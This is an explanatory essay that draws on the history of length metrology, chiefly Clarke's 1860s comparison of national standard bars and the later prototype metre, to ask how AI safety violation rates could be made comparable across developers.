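# Can a shared reference standard make AI safety scores comparable? The model of metrology

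## Measurement standards and AI safety scores

Metrology is the science of measurement. Much of its practical work is making sure that different laboratories' measurements of the same length agree. Metrologists do this by comparing their instruments with shared standards under stated conditions. AI developers also publish measurements, including safety scores. A typical safety score is a violation rate, the percentage of a model's test responses that break a safety policy.

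If one developer reports a violation rate of 2% and another reports 4%, the second model may be twice as prone to violations. But the second developer may also have written harder prompts, used a stricter grader (the person or model that decides whether a response breaks the rules), or tested a model without a content filter when the first developer's model had one. Even the counting rule could account for the whole gap. If a model gives a violating answer 2% of the time, whatever the prompt, and the tester draws two independent answers per prompt and fails the prompt when either one violates, the reported rate for that same model is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%.

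National length standards once posed a similar problem. In the 1860s, Alexander Clarke of Britain's Ordnance Survey compared several of them side by side at Southampton. Whether this kind of remedy could work for AI depends on what it consists of, which is easiest to see with a metal bar.

### The terms, on a metal bar

The *measurand* is the quantity a measurer intends to measure, together with the conditions that define it. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the field's international vocabulary, gives the example of a steel rod in a room at 23 °C whose measurand is its length at 20 °C. The rod's length at 23 °C is a different quantity, so the measurer has to apply a correction. The 20 °C is a *reference condition*, and without one "the length of the rod" has no exact value.

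A *reference standard* is an object with an assigned value against which people compare other objects, such as a master bar with a certificate stating its length at 20 °C. JCGM divides the *calibration* of an instrument into two steps. The calibrator first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the values of the standards, including the uncertainties of both, and then uses that relation to convert later readings into results. If an instrument reads 100.002 mm on a bar certified at 100.000 mm, a reading of 100.005 mm on an unknown bar becomes 100.003 mm, provided the offset is the same for both bars.

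A workshop usually calibrates its instruments against a bar that a laboratory calibrated against a better bar, and so on up to a national standard. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, defines *traceability* as a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations in which every link adds to the uncertainty. Whoever reports a result has to document the measurement and the chain, even if a national institute calibrated the instrument. Even with a perfect chain, the result may be too uncertain for its intended use.

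*Measurement uncertainty* is the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. Part of the uncertainty in the two developers' scores comes from sampling. With 500 responses each, the rates of 2% and 4% correspond to 10 and 20 violations, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 5,000 responses each, the same rates would differ by nearly six standard errors. More prompts would not correct for a grader that is too strict every time, because this *constant error* does not average out.

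### Expansion and drift

Near its reference temperature a bar's length follows a simple formula:

$$L(T) = L_0[1 + a(T - T_0)]$$

Here L₀ is the length at the reference temperature T₀, and a is the coefficient of thermal expansion, the fraction by which the material grows per degree. Gauge blocks are hard rectangular blocks that serve as length standards in workshops. A handbook on them from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a 500 mm steel block with a coefficient of 11.5 millionths per °C. The block is 28.75 micrometres longer at 25 °C than at 20 °C, and anyone who measures its temperature can subtract the difference.

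The correction introduces its own error. With a thermometer good to 0.1 °C and a coefficient known to within 0.3 millionths, NIST calculates an uncertainty of 1.33 micrometres at 25 °C, compared with 0.60 at 20 °C. The correction removes most of the effect, but the further the room is from the reference temperature, the more the result depends on the accuracy of the coefficient. Length laboratories therefore stay close to 20 °C even though they know the formula.

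A machinist can also avoid most of the correction by using a gauge block of the same material as the part. If a steel part is cut to match a steel block at 25 °C, both shrink by the same amount when they cool to the laboratory's 20 °C, and the part comes out right. An aluminium part cut to the same block comes out too short, because aluminium expands about twice as much per degree. Comparing two things under identical conditions therefore removes the effect of the conditions only if both respond to them equally. Giving two AI models the same prompts and settings is likewise a fair start, but a change of wording that barely affects one model's violation rate may affect the other's substantially.

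People use "temperature drift" loosely for both reversible expansion, where a bar returns to its old length when it cools, and permanent change in the bar's length. In this report, *drift* means only the permanent change. NIST notes that no material is completely stable, and gives the example of the English yard bar, which defined the English inch until 1959 and had been shrinking relative to the metre. Detecting this required comparing the bar with something else, because neither a thermometer nor measuring the bar against itself would have revealed it.

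NIST checks for drift by comparing each customer's block with two master blocks and recording the difference between the masters every time. If one master grows, that difference changes over the months, even though repeated readings on any given day agree as closely as before. The method would miss the change if both masters shrank at the same rate. NIST also wants at least five years of measurements before it accepts that a master block is changing. A block that changes at a steady rate remains usable because its length on any date is predictable.

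Both kinds of change have counterparts in AI testing. If a developer adds a safety instruction before every prompt, the violation rate may fall, and removing the instruction should restore the old rate, within sampling noise. A tester could therefore measure the shift and correct for it. If a company makes an unannounced update to the model without changing the product name, or replaces the model that does the grading, the tester's settings stay the same. The tester can detect the change only by rerunning a test whose result is already on record.

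### From prompt to percentage

An evaluator sends a set of prompts to the *system under test*, which may be a model alone or a model with its filters and tools. Some prompts ask openly for something harmful, while others disguise the request. The *protocol* consists of the prompts, the scoring rules and the settings, which include any standing instructions, the maximum response length, the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and the number of attempts. A grader compares each response with a written policy and marks it safe or violating. Many graders are language models, which pass some violations and flag some harmless responses. The evaluator divides the number of violations by the number of responses, so 20 violations in 1,000 responses give a score of 2%. The calculation may give some kinds of harm more weight than others.

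Readers often get that last number and little else. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. Some leave out error bars, and reports often lack the details readers need to judge the evaluations.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts the missing details into one equation, which reads as follows once the labels on its first and last terms are dropped:

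$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Y is the reported score. θ is the underlying property of the model that the test is supposed to reveal, h is whatever process turns that property into a score, and ε is the remaining error. Costa wrote the equation for forecasts of AI capability, but it fits a violation rate just as well. The remaining letters are the things a reader would have to ask the two developers about:

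| Symbol | Meaning | How it could separate 2% from 4% |
|---|---|---|
| m | model | One model really does violate the policy more often |
| b | benchmark (the test) | One test contains more disguised requests |
| v | version of the test | One developer used a revision without the easy prompts |
| p | prompting or agent protocol | One developer put a safety instruction ahead of every prompt |
| r | resources while answering | One model had more room to reason before it replied |
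| j | judge (the grader) | One grader counts partial help as a violation |
| t | date | One company updated its model between the two tests |

Costa calls this an accounting identity and does not fit it to data, which is the main difference from the formula for the bar. The expansion formula contains a number, a, that has been measured for steel and applies to other steel bars to within a few per cent. Costa's h has no stated form or coefficients, so it identifies which conditions to match but provides no way to correct for those that differ. It also allows the conditions to interact. For example, a grader that counts partial help as a violation will hardly change the violation rate of a model that refuses in one line, but it could add several points to the rate of a model that refuses at length and reveals some details.

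Costa points out a further difficulty, which is that θ may have more than one dimension. A model can be strict about weapons and lax about self-harm. Its overall violation rate then depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains, so two developers using different mixtures could rank the same two models in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

### Calls for a metrology of AI

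In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) asked researchers to treat a benchmark as an instrument and to report its precision and its resolution, meaning the smallest difference it can detect. Their example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers measured language systems against these ratings, which Welty and colleagues likened to the original metre rod. The ratings were imprecise, with a typical standard deviation of 1.7 points for a single pair. When Welty and colleagues collected ratings again from new people, the average for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. The words were the same, but the world and the raters had changed, which makes this a fair example of drift in a reference.

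Welty and colleagues then compared four published systems, which had scored between 0.739 and 0.841 on WS353, with each rater separately. No pair of systems differed significantly, and they concluded that WS353 could not tell the four apart. This is probably too strong. Their published figures match a test that treats two systems' results as unrelated samples, although both systems were compared with the same raters. A paired test would have cancelled out each rater's peculiarities. The systems also kept their order on two new sets of ratings. But the scores themselves shifted so much that the weakest system's score on the original ratings was higher than the strongest system's score on one of the new sets. Anyone comparing those two scores would have ranked the systems backwards. A reader comparing a safety score of 2% from one developer with 4% from another could make the same mistake.

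*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls for a separate profession of "model metrology", arguing that scientists once built their own microscopes but eventually left the job to specialists. It proposes tests with narrow tasks, explicit rules and freshly generated questions, along with software that customers can run with their own models and requirements. Its motivating case is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline did not offer but then had to honour. High scores on general benchmarks would not have predicted that failure. The proposal serves a different need from comparability and partly works against it. If every customer generates a private test with new questions, each may learn more about its own chatbot, but two customers' scores will be harder to compare than before unless somebody links the tests.

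*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It describes current risk measurements as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, and separately warns that a test may not capture the trait it names. It explicitly aims for more reliable comparisons between AI systems, which it says better metrology would allow. It says better metrology would also permit smaller safety margins and help identify when a system has crossed a threshold that calls for action. The document presents this as a research area and does not propose a particular reference standard.

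Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a formal account of when a number represents a property of an AI system at all. The proposal combines metrology and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits through tests) with measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability, and the representational theory of measurement. Under the representational theory, a scale is legitimate only if the things being measured stand in the right relations to one another. Even a ranking requires that if A is at least as safe as B, and B as C, then A is at least as safe as C. Perrier warns that a single scale may not exist when one system does better on some tasks and worse on others. Calling one system "twice as safe" as another requires more than a ranking. Two models might have violation rates of 2% and 4% on one test, but harder prompts might turn those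 rates into 30% and 35%.

Perrier also distinguishes the parts of an AI system by the kind of measurement that applies to them. The chips' power consumption can be traced in the usual way to the watt, a unit of the international system. Measuring behaviour is closer to psychometrics, which infers a trait from a pattern of answers. The violation rate in a safety test therefore has no unit comparable to the watt, and any common reference for it would have to be something people construct and agree to use, such as a fixed test or a model with an accepted score on it.

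## The comparison of national length standards at Southampton in the 1860s

In 1860 length also depended on references that people had made and agreed to use. A country's unit was in practice the length of a particular metal bar, and different countries had different bars. That year the Russian government, at the suggestion of its astronomer Otto Struve, invited Prussia, Belgium, France and Britain to join their surveys into one measurement across Europe. To combine the surveys, they had to know the exact ratios between the lengths of the bars.

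Clarke and James published those ratios in 1867 in *Abstract of the Results of the Comparisons of the Standards of Length*. Colonel Henry James, who directed the Ordnance Survey, wrote the preface, and Clarke designed the apparatus and wrote the rest. The joined surveys would form a chain of triangles from Valentia, an island off south-west Ireland, to Orsk on the Ural river. James put the arc at about 75° of longitude, but the two places are only about 69° apart, which is roughly 4,700 km at latitude 52°. Astronomers could find the difference in longitude by exchanging telegraph signals. That difference and the arc's length would together test the accepted size and shape of the Earth, which came from arcs running north and south.

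A survey of this kind measures very few distances directly. The surveyors measure a baseline a few kilometres long with rods, then observe angles and use them to calculate every other distance as a multiple of the baseline. If the rods are ten millionths longer than the surveyors think, every distance in that country is wrong by the same proportion, and observing more angles will not reveal the error. Over the whole arc, ten millionths is 47 metres. Kershaw (2008), in *The Reality of Precision in the 19th Century*, estimates that baseline measurements improved from about 100 parts per million in the 1740s to about one part per million by the mid-19th century. The British worked in feet, and most continental surveyors in toises, an old French unit of just under two metres. An error of several millionths in the ratio of the foot to the toise would have cancelled much of that improvement.

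The British government invited the other countries to send their bars to Southampton, where the Ordnance Survey had a building for comparing them. Clarke had a toise from Prussia, another from Belgium, and a Russian bar two toises long. For the metre he used a platinum bar belonging to the Royal Society, which the French astronomer François Arago had compared with the standard in Paris. He also had several copies of the English yard and some 10-foot bars from Britain, India and Australia. Austria promised a bar, but the war of 1866 intervened. In a referee's report of June 1873, William Hallowes Miller recommended publishing a continuation in which Clarke added Austria, Spain, the United States and others.

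Clarke used copy No. 55 of the yard, a bar of Swedish iron, as a common link between the bars instead of comparing every bar with every other. He expressed small differences in millionths of a yard, each a little under a micrometre.

### The room and the routine

Clarke's first precaution against temperature changes was the design of the building. The bar room measured 20 feet by 11 and had double walls, the outer one 2 feet thick, under a roof of slate and 9 inches of concrete. A second brick building enclosed the room. Observers entered through two doors and could close the first before opening the second. The observers and the two candles that lit the bars still added heat, and the thermometers rose by 0.035 °F during an average visit.

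The microscopes stood on stone piers, and the bars lay on a heavy beam in front of them. The piers and the beam had separate foundations, and the floor rested on blocks of india-rubber, so walking around the room did not disturb either. One division on a microscope's measuring screw corresponded to about 0.8 millionths of a yard.

Each bar had wells for small thermometers. Clarke's team often compared these thermometers with standard thermometers in a trough of water. They had checked the standard thermometers at every fifth degree by sliding a detached column of mercury along the tube. The column is longer where the bore is narrower, so its length at each position shows how far the tube departs from an even scale. The temperature Clarke used to correct a length therefore depended on a chain of calibrations.

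Two bars being compared usually lay in the same box, about 3 inches apart. Clarke assumed that they were at the same temperature and attributed any small disagreement between their thermometers to instrument error, since the thermometers could miss changes of two or three hundredths of a degree. A real difference of 0.03 °F between two 10-foot steel bars would change their apparent difference in length by about 0.6 millionths of a yard, more than twice the error that Clarke stated for most such comparisons. To guard against this, he swapped the bars so that each lay next to the observer about half the time.

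At each visit the observer read the thermometers, then bar A, then bar B. The observer then refocused on B, read it again, read A again, and finished with the thermometers. Clarke does not explain this order, but it makes the average time of the two A readings the same as that of the two B readings. If the room warms steadily during the visit, both bars are therefore read at the same average room temperature.

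A series consisted of about ten such visits, at three or four a day. The team then took the bars out and set them up afresh for another series. Clarke saw little use in adding readings while the set-up stayed the same, because something like a speck of dust on the edge of a line causes a constant error. Undoing and remaking the adjustments gave such errors a chance to change. Some observers also consistently placed certain lines one or two screw divisions to one side, and the only remedy Clarke knew was to use as many skilled observers as possible.

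Clarke had to control how a bar was supported as well as its temperature. A bar resting on its ends sags in the middle, which compresses its upper surface and brings marks on that surface closer together. Clarke tested the effect on a 40-inch iron bar, with upright wires attached to exaggerate it. When he moved the supports from near the middle to the ends, the distance between the outer marks changed by 106.5 millionths of a yard. The theory of elastic rods gave 107.5, although he had estimated the bar's stiffness from the same observations. The makers of the yard bars had avoided most of this by drilling wells halfway through the metal and putting the marks at the bottom, at the level where bending neither stretches nor compresses the bar. Clarke also insisted on supporting each bar at the same points every time.

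### How fast each bar expands

The yard's reference temperature was 62 °F, and Clarke's team took most readings within 2 °F of it. They took a few at the lowest temperature they could reach, which showed how the difference in length between two bars changed as both cooled.

To find how fast one bar expands on its own, Clarke had to keep two bars at very different temperatures. In outline, he compared bar A at 100 °F with bar B at 40 °F, then exchanged their temperatures, and finally compared them when both were equally warm. If that last comparison is at 40 °F, the calculation is simple:

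$$(A_{100} - B_{40}) - (A_{40} - B_{40}) = A_{100} - A_{40}$$

B is the same length in both comparisons, so it drops out and leaves the amount by which A grew over 60 degrees. Repeating this with the hot B gives B's expansion. The practical difficulty was that a hot bar cools while the observer is reading it. Clarke laid the bar between two long copper tanks, ran a constant stream of hot water through them and wrapped everything in blankets. The cold bar lay between tanks of cold water, and the team waited for winter weather. About 6,500 readings of microscopes and thermometers gave the first four coefficients here:

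| Bar | Material | Expansion per °F, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Indian 10-foot | Bronze (Baily's metal) | 9.8277 ± 0.0057 |
| Indian 10-foot | Cast steel | 6.3478 ± 0.0056 |
| Ordnance 10-foot, first | Wrought iron | 6.4729 ± 0.0031 |
| Ordnance 10-foot, second | Wrought iron | 6.4773 ± 0.0033 |
| Yard No. 55 | Swedish iron | 6.5145 |
| Ordnance toise | Cast steel | about 6.06 |

The ± figures are *probable errors*, the usual measure at the time. The true error has an even chance of being smaller than the probable error. The value for the Ordnance toise, a bar that Clarke used as an intermediate standard for measuring the foreign toises, follows from the two lengths he gives for it, one at 62 °F and one at 61.25 °F.

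Suppose that somebody compares the bronze and steel Indian bars at 72 °F and treats them as equal in expansion. The bronze bar has grown more than the steel one over those ten degrees, and a 10-foot bar is 10/3 yards long, so the error is

$$\tfrac{10}{3} \times (9.8277 - 6.3478) \times 10 \approx 116 \text{ millionths of a yard}$$

or about a tenth of a millimetre. Clarke's probable error for comparing two such bars was typically 0.26 millionths of a yard, so ignoring the difference between the metals would have produced an error some 450 times as large. In a survey unit the same proportion would have shifted the full arc by about 160 metres.

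Errors in the two expansion coefficients would leave an uncertainty of about 0.27 millionths of a yard in the corrected difference between the bars at 72 °F, as much as the comparison itself contributed, but only 0.05 millionths at 64 °F. Clarke therefore controlled the temperature first, as modern length laboratories do, and corrected only for the temperature effect that remained.

Bars of the same metal can also have different coefficients of expansion. The coefficients of the two wrought-iron bars agree within their errors, but those of the two cast-steel bars differ by more than 4%. Applying the Indian steel bar's coefficient to the Ordnance toise at 72 °F would give a length that is wrong by nearly three parts per million, which is more than the error of a good baseline.

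Even a difference of less than a degree between reference temperatures needed a correction. The toise had its standard length at 16.25 °C (61.25 °F) and the yard at 62 °F. To express the toise in yards, Clarke had to allow for the 0.75 °F difference, which at 6.5145 millionths per °F came to 4.886 millionths. Omitting this correction would have caused an error of about 23 metres over the length of the arc.

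### Ten comparisons and one missing bar

Continental surveyors traced their toises back to the Toise of Peru, an iron bar made in 1735 for a French expedition to measure an arc in Peru. Reports had reached Clarke that by 1858 at the latest it was too damaged for useful comparisons, so he relied on a record of earlier ones. The Paris instrument maker Fortin had made two direct copies, one in 1821 for Wilhelm Struve, Otto's father, and one in 1823 for the astronomer Friedrich Bessel. Arago had certified both. Struve had used his copy to determine the length of a Russian bar called N, and then compared N with another Russian bar, P, and with the Prussian toise. General Baeyer of Prussia had compared the Prussian and Belgian toises with Bessel's copy.

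Clarke added three comparisons of his own between the visiting bars and the Ordnance toise. The length of a visiting bar was the distance between its end faces, whereas that of the Ordnance toise was the distance between engraved lines. He therefore pressed a small steel piece carrying a line against each end of the visiting bar and measured from line to line. When the two pieces touched, their lines were 565.85 millionths of a yard apart, so he subtracted that amount from the measurement.

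Clarke now had ten comparisons from which to find the lengths of seven bars relative to the Toise of Peru. Seven perfect comparisons would have been enough, but no set of lengths fitted all ten exactly. He therefore used *least squares*, which selects the lengths that make the sum of the squared disagreements as small as possible. For example, if A is measured as 1.0 longer than B, and B as 1.0 longer than C, then A should be 2.0 longer than C. If a direct comparison gives 2.3 instead, least squares spreads the disagreement of 0.3 equally over the three comparisons, giving differences of 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2. The difference between each measured value and its adjusted value, here 0.1, is called the *residual*.

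The ten comparisons and their residuals, in millionths of a yard, were:

| Comparison | Made by | Measured difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struve's copy − Toise of Peru | Arago | 0 | −0.07 |
| Bessel's copy − Toise of Peru | Arago | −1.97 | +0.07 |
| N − twice Struve's copy | Struve | +30.81 | −0.03 |
| P − N | Struve | −44.63 | −0.35 |
| Twice Prussian toise − N | Struve | −35.06 | +0.31 |
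| Prussian toise − Bessel's copy | Baeyer | −0.47 | +0.32 |
| Belgian toise − Bessel's copy | Baeyer | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Prussian toise − Ordnance toise | Southampton | −154.52 | −0.95 |
| Belgian toise − Ordnance toise | Southampton | −156.33 | +0.26 |
| P − twice Ordnance toise | Southampton | −321.52 | +0.35 |

By this calculation the Ordnance toise was longer than the Toise of Peru by 153.42 millionths of a yard, with a probable error of 0.30. Clarke had separately built up the length of the Ordnance toise from yard No. 55, so he could now give the length of the Toise of Peru as 2.13151201 yards.

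Clarke's stated error of 0.30 millionths of a yard is too small for the first step of the chain. He regretted that he had no information about the precision of Arago's work. Kershaw reports that the comparator behind the 1821 certificate could detect only differences of 1/200 mm or more, which is about 2.5 parts per million of a toise, or 5.5 millionths of a yard. Clarke was reassured that the Prussian toise came out almost the same length through Struve's copy as through Bessel's. This is good evidence that Arago's two results were consistent with each other. But if the Toise of Peru had worn ends, or if Arago's instrument had a constant error, both copies would have been affected, and no comparison among the standards derived from them could reveal it.

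This weakness had only a limited effect on the arc, because surveyors who had used P or another bar that came to Southampton needed only its ratio to the yard, which Clarke had measured independently of Arago. An error in the certificates would have changed the stated lengths of all these bars relative to the Toise of Peru, but not relative to one another.

### Two routes to the metre

French law had defined the metre as 443.296/864 of the Toise of Peru, so Clarke could check his result by multiplying his value for the toise by that fraction. This gave a metre of 1.09362355 yards. He also calculated the metre from the Royal Society's platinum bar, which he measured at 61.25 °F. He subtracted 153.20 millionths of a yard for the bar's contraction down to 32 °F, the metre's reference temperature, then added 19.24 millionths because Arago had reportedly found the bar too short by that amount.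 This gave 1.09362446 yards, 0.91 millionths of a yard more than the first result.

This agreement is closer than one would expect, given the weaknesses of the second route. The contraction came from an older coefficient for platinum, by the French physicist Borda, and a 1% error in that coefficient would have changed the result by 1.5 millionths. Clarke's only source for Arago's correction was a statement that Captain Kater had printed in 1818. Clarke adopted the first value because he could not assign a probable error to the second.

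Later measurements agreed with neither result. *Units of Length*, by De Vanssay de Blavous, gives Clarke's ratio as 39.370432 inches to the metre and the ratio Benoît and Chaney obtained near Paris as 39.370113. The latter became the legal British ratio in 1898. The two differ by 8 parts per million, more than forty times Clarke's stated error. Shrinkage of the bronze yard cannot explain the difference, because it would have raised the number of inches in a metre, and the later figure is lower. Part of the difference may come from the definition of the metre, which Clarke took as a fraction of the toise and which by 1898 was the length of a bar. But his second route also started from a metre bar, so one or more of its steps was probably wrong by several millionths, in the direction that happened to make his two results agree.

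### Where the comparisons disagreed

Clarke got a clearer warning from the 10-foot bars. He could not compare a yard directly with a 10-foot bar, so he used bars with intermediate marks. One of the Ordnance's iron bars was marked off into a yard, four single feet and another yard. He compared the yards with No. 55 and the feet with a standard foot, then added up the results. He did nearly the same for the Indian steel bar. By this method, the steel bar came out 49.54 millionths of a yard longer than the iron one.

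He had also compared each whole bar with the Ordnance Survey's older standard bar. By subtracting one result from the other, he found the steel bar longer by only 44.90. This was 4.64 less than his other result, but the combined probable error of the four comparisons was 0.54.

Least squares divided the disagreement among the four comparisons, leaving residuals of 0.93 to 1.24, compared with stated errors of 0.25 to 0.30. Clarke and James conclude that constant error had affected some or all of the series, but they do not say where it came from. The bronze and steel Indian bars were each compared with two other bars, and both pairs of comparisons show the bronze bar to be longer than the steel one by exactly 132.08. All of those comparisons were between whole 10-foot bars, so the most likely source of the error is the lengths pieced together from yards and feet, although the comparison between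 the two iron Ordnance bars could also be responsible.

The toises had a similar problem. At Southampton the Prussian toise was longer than the Belgian one by 1.81 millionths of a yard. When Baeyer compared the same two bars with Bessel's copy in 1852, he found a difference of 0.02 millionths, with a probable error of 0.40. If the stated errors were right, a disagreement this large between the two comparisons would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

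Following each route through the ten comparisons separately suggests which bar to suspect. There are four ways to get from the Toise of Peru to the Ordnance toise:

| Route | Excess of the Ordnance toise over the Toise of Peru (millionths of a yard) |
|---|---|
| Bessel's copy, Prussian toise | 152.08 |
| Struve's copy, N, Prussian toise | 152.40 |
| Struve's copy, N, P | 153.85 |
| Bessel's copy, Belgian toise | 153.87 |

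Both routes through the Prussian toise give about 152.2, and both routes that avoid it give about 153.9. Struve and Baeyer had agreed on the length of the Prussian toise, so the simplest explanations are that it had grown by about 1.6 millionths of a yard since they measured it, or that Clarke's comparison of it contained a constant error of that size. Clarke's data cannot distinguish between the two. He had compared the Prussian toise with the Ordnance toise on 25 days, taking 2,340 microscope readings, but had spent only eight days on the Belgian toise. The Prussian comparison had the most readings and the smallest stated error, 0.15, but also the largest residual in the network, 0.95.

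Clarke nevertheless called the ten comparisons remarkably consistent, which was reasonable for his purpose. The spread between the four routes is less than one part per million, or about 4 metres over the arc. The stated probable errors are harder to defend, since they describe how well repeated readings agreed and leave out errors common to all the readings.

Others made the same mistake in the field. Kershaw describes a baseline of more than 14 km that the Spanish engineer Carlos Ibáñez measured near Madrid in the 1850s, with a claimed probable error of 2.5 mm. Ibáñez calculated the error for the middle of five sections and extended it to the whole line using a rule for random errors, which partly cancel. But part of the error came from calibrating his measuring rod, and that part was the same in every section. Over five equal sections, a random error grows by a factor of about 2.2, while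 a constant one grows by a factor of 5. Kershaw argues that geodesists, as the first users to need better standards than those available, helped bring about the Metre Convention of 1875, the treaty that led to a new international metre.

### Checking for drift

Clarke was able to check for permanent change in length using one of the Indian bars. The Ordnance Survey had compared this bar with its own standard bar in 1831 and again in the 1840s. The Indian bar was later taken to St Petersburg, where Struve compared it with his own standard. At Southampton, Clarke compared it with the Ordnance Survey's bar again.

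In 1831 the Indian bar was shorter than the other by 22.25 millionths of a yard. The difference was 24.03 millionths in 1847 and 22.60 in Clarke's new comparison. From the first measurement to the last, after more than thirty years and a journey to Russia, it had changed by 0.35 millionths of a yard, about a tenth of a millionth of the bars' length. Clarke was very satisfied with this.

The middle result is almost 1.8 away from the first, and the next result moved most of the way back. This looks more like error in the comparisons than a real change in the bars' lengths, so the comparisons could have missed a drift of one or two millionths of a yard. The two bars were also similar in material and design, so, like NIST's pair of master blocks, they could have shrunk together undetected.

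### A similar comparison for AI models

Many people in the 1860s managed without such comparisons. A superintendent of the Royal Gun Factory at Woolwich told a parliamentary committee in 1862 that he had obtained his inch by averaging half a dozen sets of gauges from a London instrument maker. Kershaw points out that manufacturers could make interchangeable parts by using the same gauges, whatever the gauges' true length. An AI developer that runs an internal safety test on each new model is in much the same position as the gun factory. The test can show whether the new model violates the policy more often than the old one, and it needs to agree with other tests only when someone wants to compare developers.

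For that comparison, one laboratory following Clarke's procedure would test both models on the same prompts, with the same grader and over the same days. The order of testing matters here too. Suppose the laboratory tests model A on Monday and Tuesday and model B on Thursday and Friday, and the grader's supplier updates it on Wednesday. The update then affects only B's scores. If the laboratory alternates between the models all week, the update affects both models' scores, but it cancels out only if the new grader treats the two models' answers alike. Otherwise, the laboratory needs a separate correction for the grader.

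Where conditions cannot be matched, the laboratory would need a measured coefficient for each model. Suppose a safety instruction in front of every prompt lowers model A's violation rate from 4% to 1% and model B's from 2% to 1.8%. The average reduction is 1.6 percentage points. Someone who knew only that average and A's 1% rate with the instruction would estimate A's rate without it at 2.6% instead of the correct 4%. The models in this example differ in their response to the instruction by a factor of 15, whereas Clarke's two cast-steel bars differed in their response to heat by more than 4%. A model's coefficient could also change with the next update, while a bar's remains usable for years.

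Redundant links would take more care than they did at Southampton. If a laboratory scores three models in a single run and subtracts the scores, the differences always add up, so the check cannot reveal an error. The comparisons have to be separate, with fresh samples of prompts and a new set-up each time, and preferably different staff. Suppose A exceeds B by 1.0 percentage point in one comparison, B exceeds C by 0.5 in another, and A exceeds C by 2.4 in a third. The first two results imply a difference of 1.5 between A and C, so there is a discrepancy of 0.9. If these were bars and sampling error could not explain the discrepancy, somebody would have made a mistake, because a bar has only one length at 62 °F. With models, the third comparison may have used a different mixture of prompts, on which A really did worse. Spreading the 0.9 across the three results would then hide a real difference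 between the models. The laboratories would therefore have to agree on the kinds of prompts, and the proportion of each, before they could interpret a discrepancy as an error.

They would also have to publish the separate comparisons and the residuals. Clarke's final table lists the Prussian toise in yards to eight decimal places, with no sign of disagreement about its length. Readers can discover the disagreement only because he also printed the ten comparisons.

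## The prototype metre and kilogram: shared references that had to be rechecked

Clarke's comparisons depended on several governments lending their bars to one survey office, and nobody was obliged to repeat them. Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention on 20 May 1875. It made the work permanent by creating a joint laboratory outside Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name), to keep a prototype metre and a prototype kilogram and compare the national copies with them. A committee of scientists, the CIPM, supervises BIPM, and a General Conference of the member states makes the main decisions.

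The London firm Johnson Matthey made thirty metre bars from an alloy of 90% platinum and 10% iridium. Bar No. 6 matched the old French metre bar as closely as anyone could measure, so it became the prototype metre. In 1889 the first General Conference adopted the metre and kilogram prototypes, and BIPM reported how far each country's copies differed from them. Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, suggest this was the first formal international comparison of mass and length standards.

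The copies did not have to be exact, because each came with a certified measurement of its difference from the prototype. The United States received metre bar No. 27, which was 1.6 micrometres short, give or take 0.2. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) lists two American kilograms, K20 and K4, as 39 and 75 micrograms light in 1889. Two countries could compare their standards by subtracting one certified difference from the other, without sending either standard abroad. The prototype was now the common link, as yard No. 55 had been at Southampton, so any change in it would affect every country's results.

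### Agreeing on a temperature

The prototype metre had its official length at 0 °C. Doiron (2007), in *20 °C*, explains that thermometers were too poor in the late 19th century for the accuracy that length comparisons needed, and that melting ice and boiling water were the best-known fixed points. The melting point depends 3,700 times less on air pressure. A metre certificate therefore gave a bar's length at 0 °C and an equation for its expansion, which for No. 27 had this form:

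$$L(t) = 1\text{ m} - 1.6\ \mu\text{m} + at + bt^2$$

Here t is the temperature in °C, a is about 8.7 micrometres per degree for this alloy, and the small term with b accounts for the bar expanding slightly faster as it warms. At 20 °C the bar is about 0.17 mm longer than at 0 °C. A thermometer error of just over 0.02 °C changes the calculated length by 0.2 micrometres, as much as the uncertainty on the certificate.

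This suited a laboratory, but factories needed parts that fitted together in a warm workshop. If a steel part and a brass part are both 100 mm long at 0 °C, the brass one is about 15 micrometres longer at 20 °C. Engineers wanted the length on the drawing to be the length at workshop temperature, but they had not agreed on what that temperature was. Carl Edvard Johansson, the Swedish inventor of the gauge block, bought measuring equipment from several firms and worked out which temperature each was using. He found 62 °F at Brown & Sharpe in the United States, 25 °C at a Berlin firm, 14 °C at one in Chemnitz, and 0 °C at the French state works. The two German firms' 100 mm steel blocks would have differed in length by nearly 13 micrometres.

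Johansson accidentally added another reference temperature, probably because of a small disagreement between two laboratories. In 1905 he sent a 3-inch block to the US Bureau of Standards, which reported its length at 27.2 °C. He calculated from the block's expansion that the Bureau's measurement would be nearly right if the reference temperature were 66 °F, so he marked his blocks for the American market 66 °F. In 1920 a Bureau official wrote that he had no idea where this temperature came from.

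The General Conference endorsed 0 °C as the reference temperature for industrial standards in the 1910s, but most of industry ignored it. In the 1920s, two French proposals would have kept 0 °C by treating every material as if it expanded by 11 millionths of its length per degree. Doiron estimates that this would have removed about 90% of the thermal error for iron and steel. American and German metrologists rejected the idea, partly because real gauge blocks expand at rates that differ from the assumed figure and from one another. In 1927 the United States also proposed that BIPM's certificates include all relevant test data, so that other laboratories could reproduce the test conditions or convert the results to other conditions.

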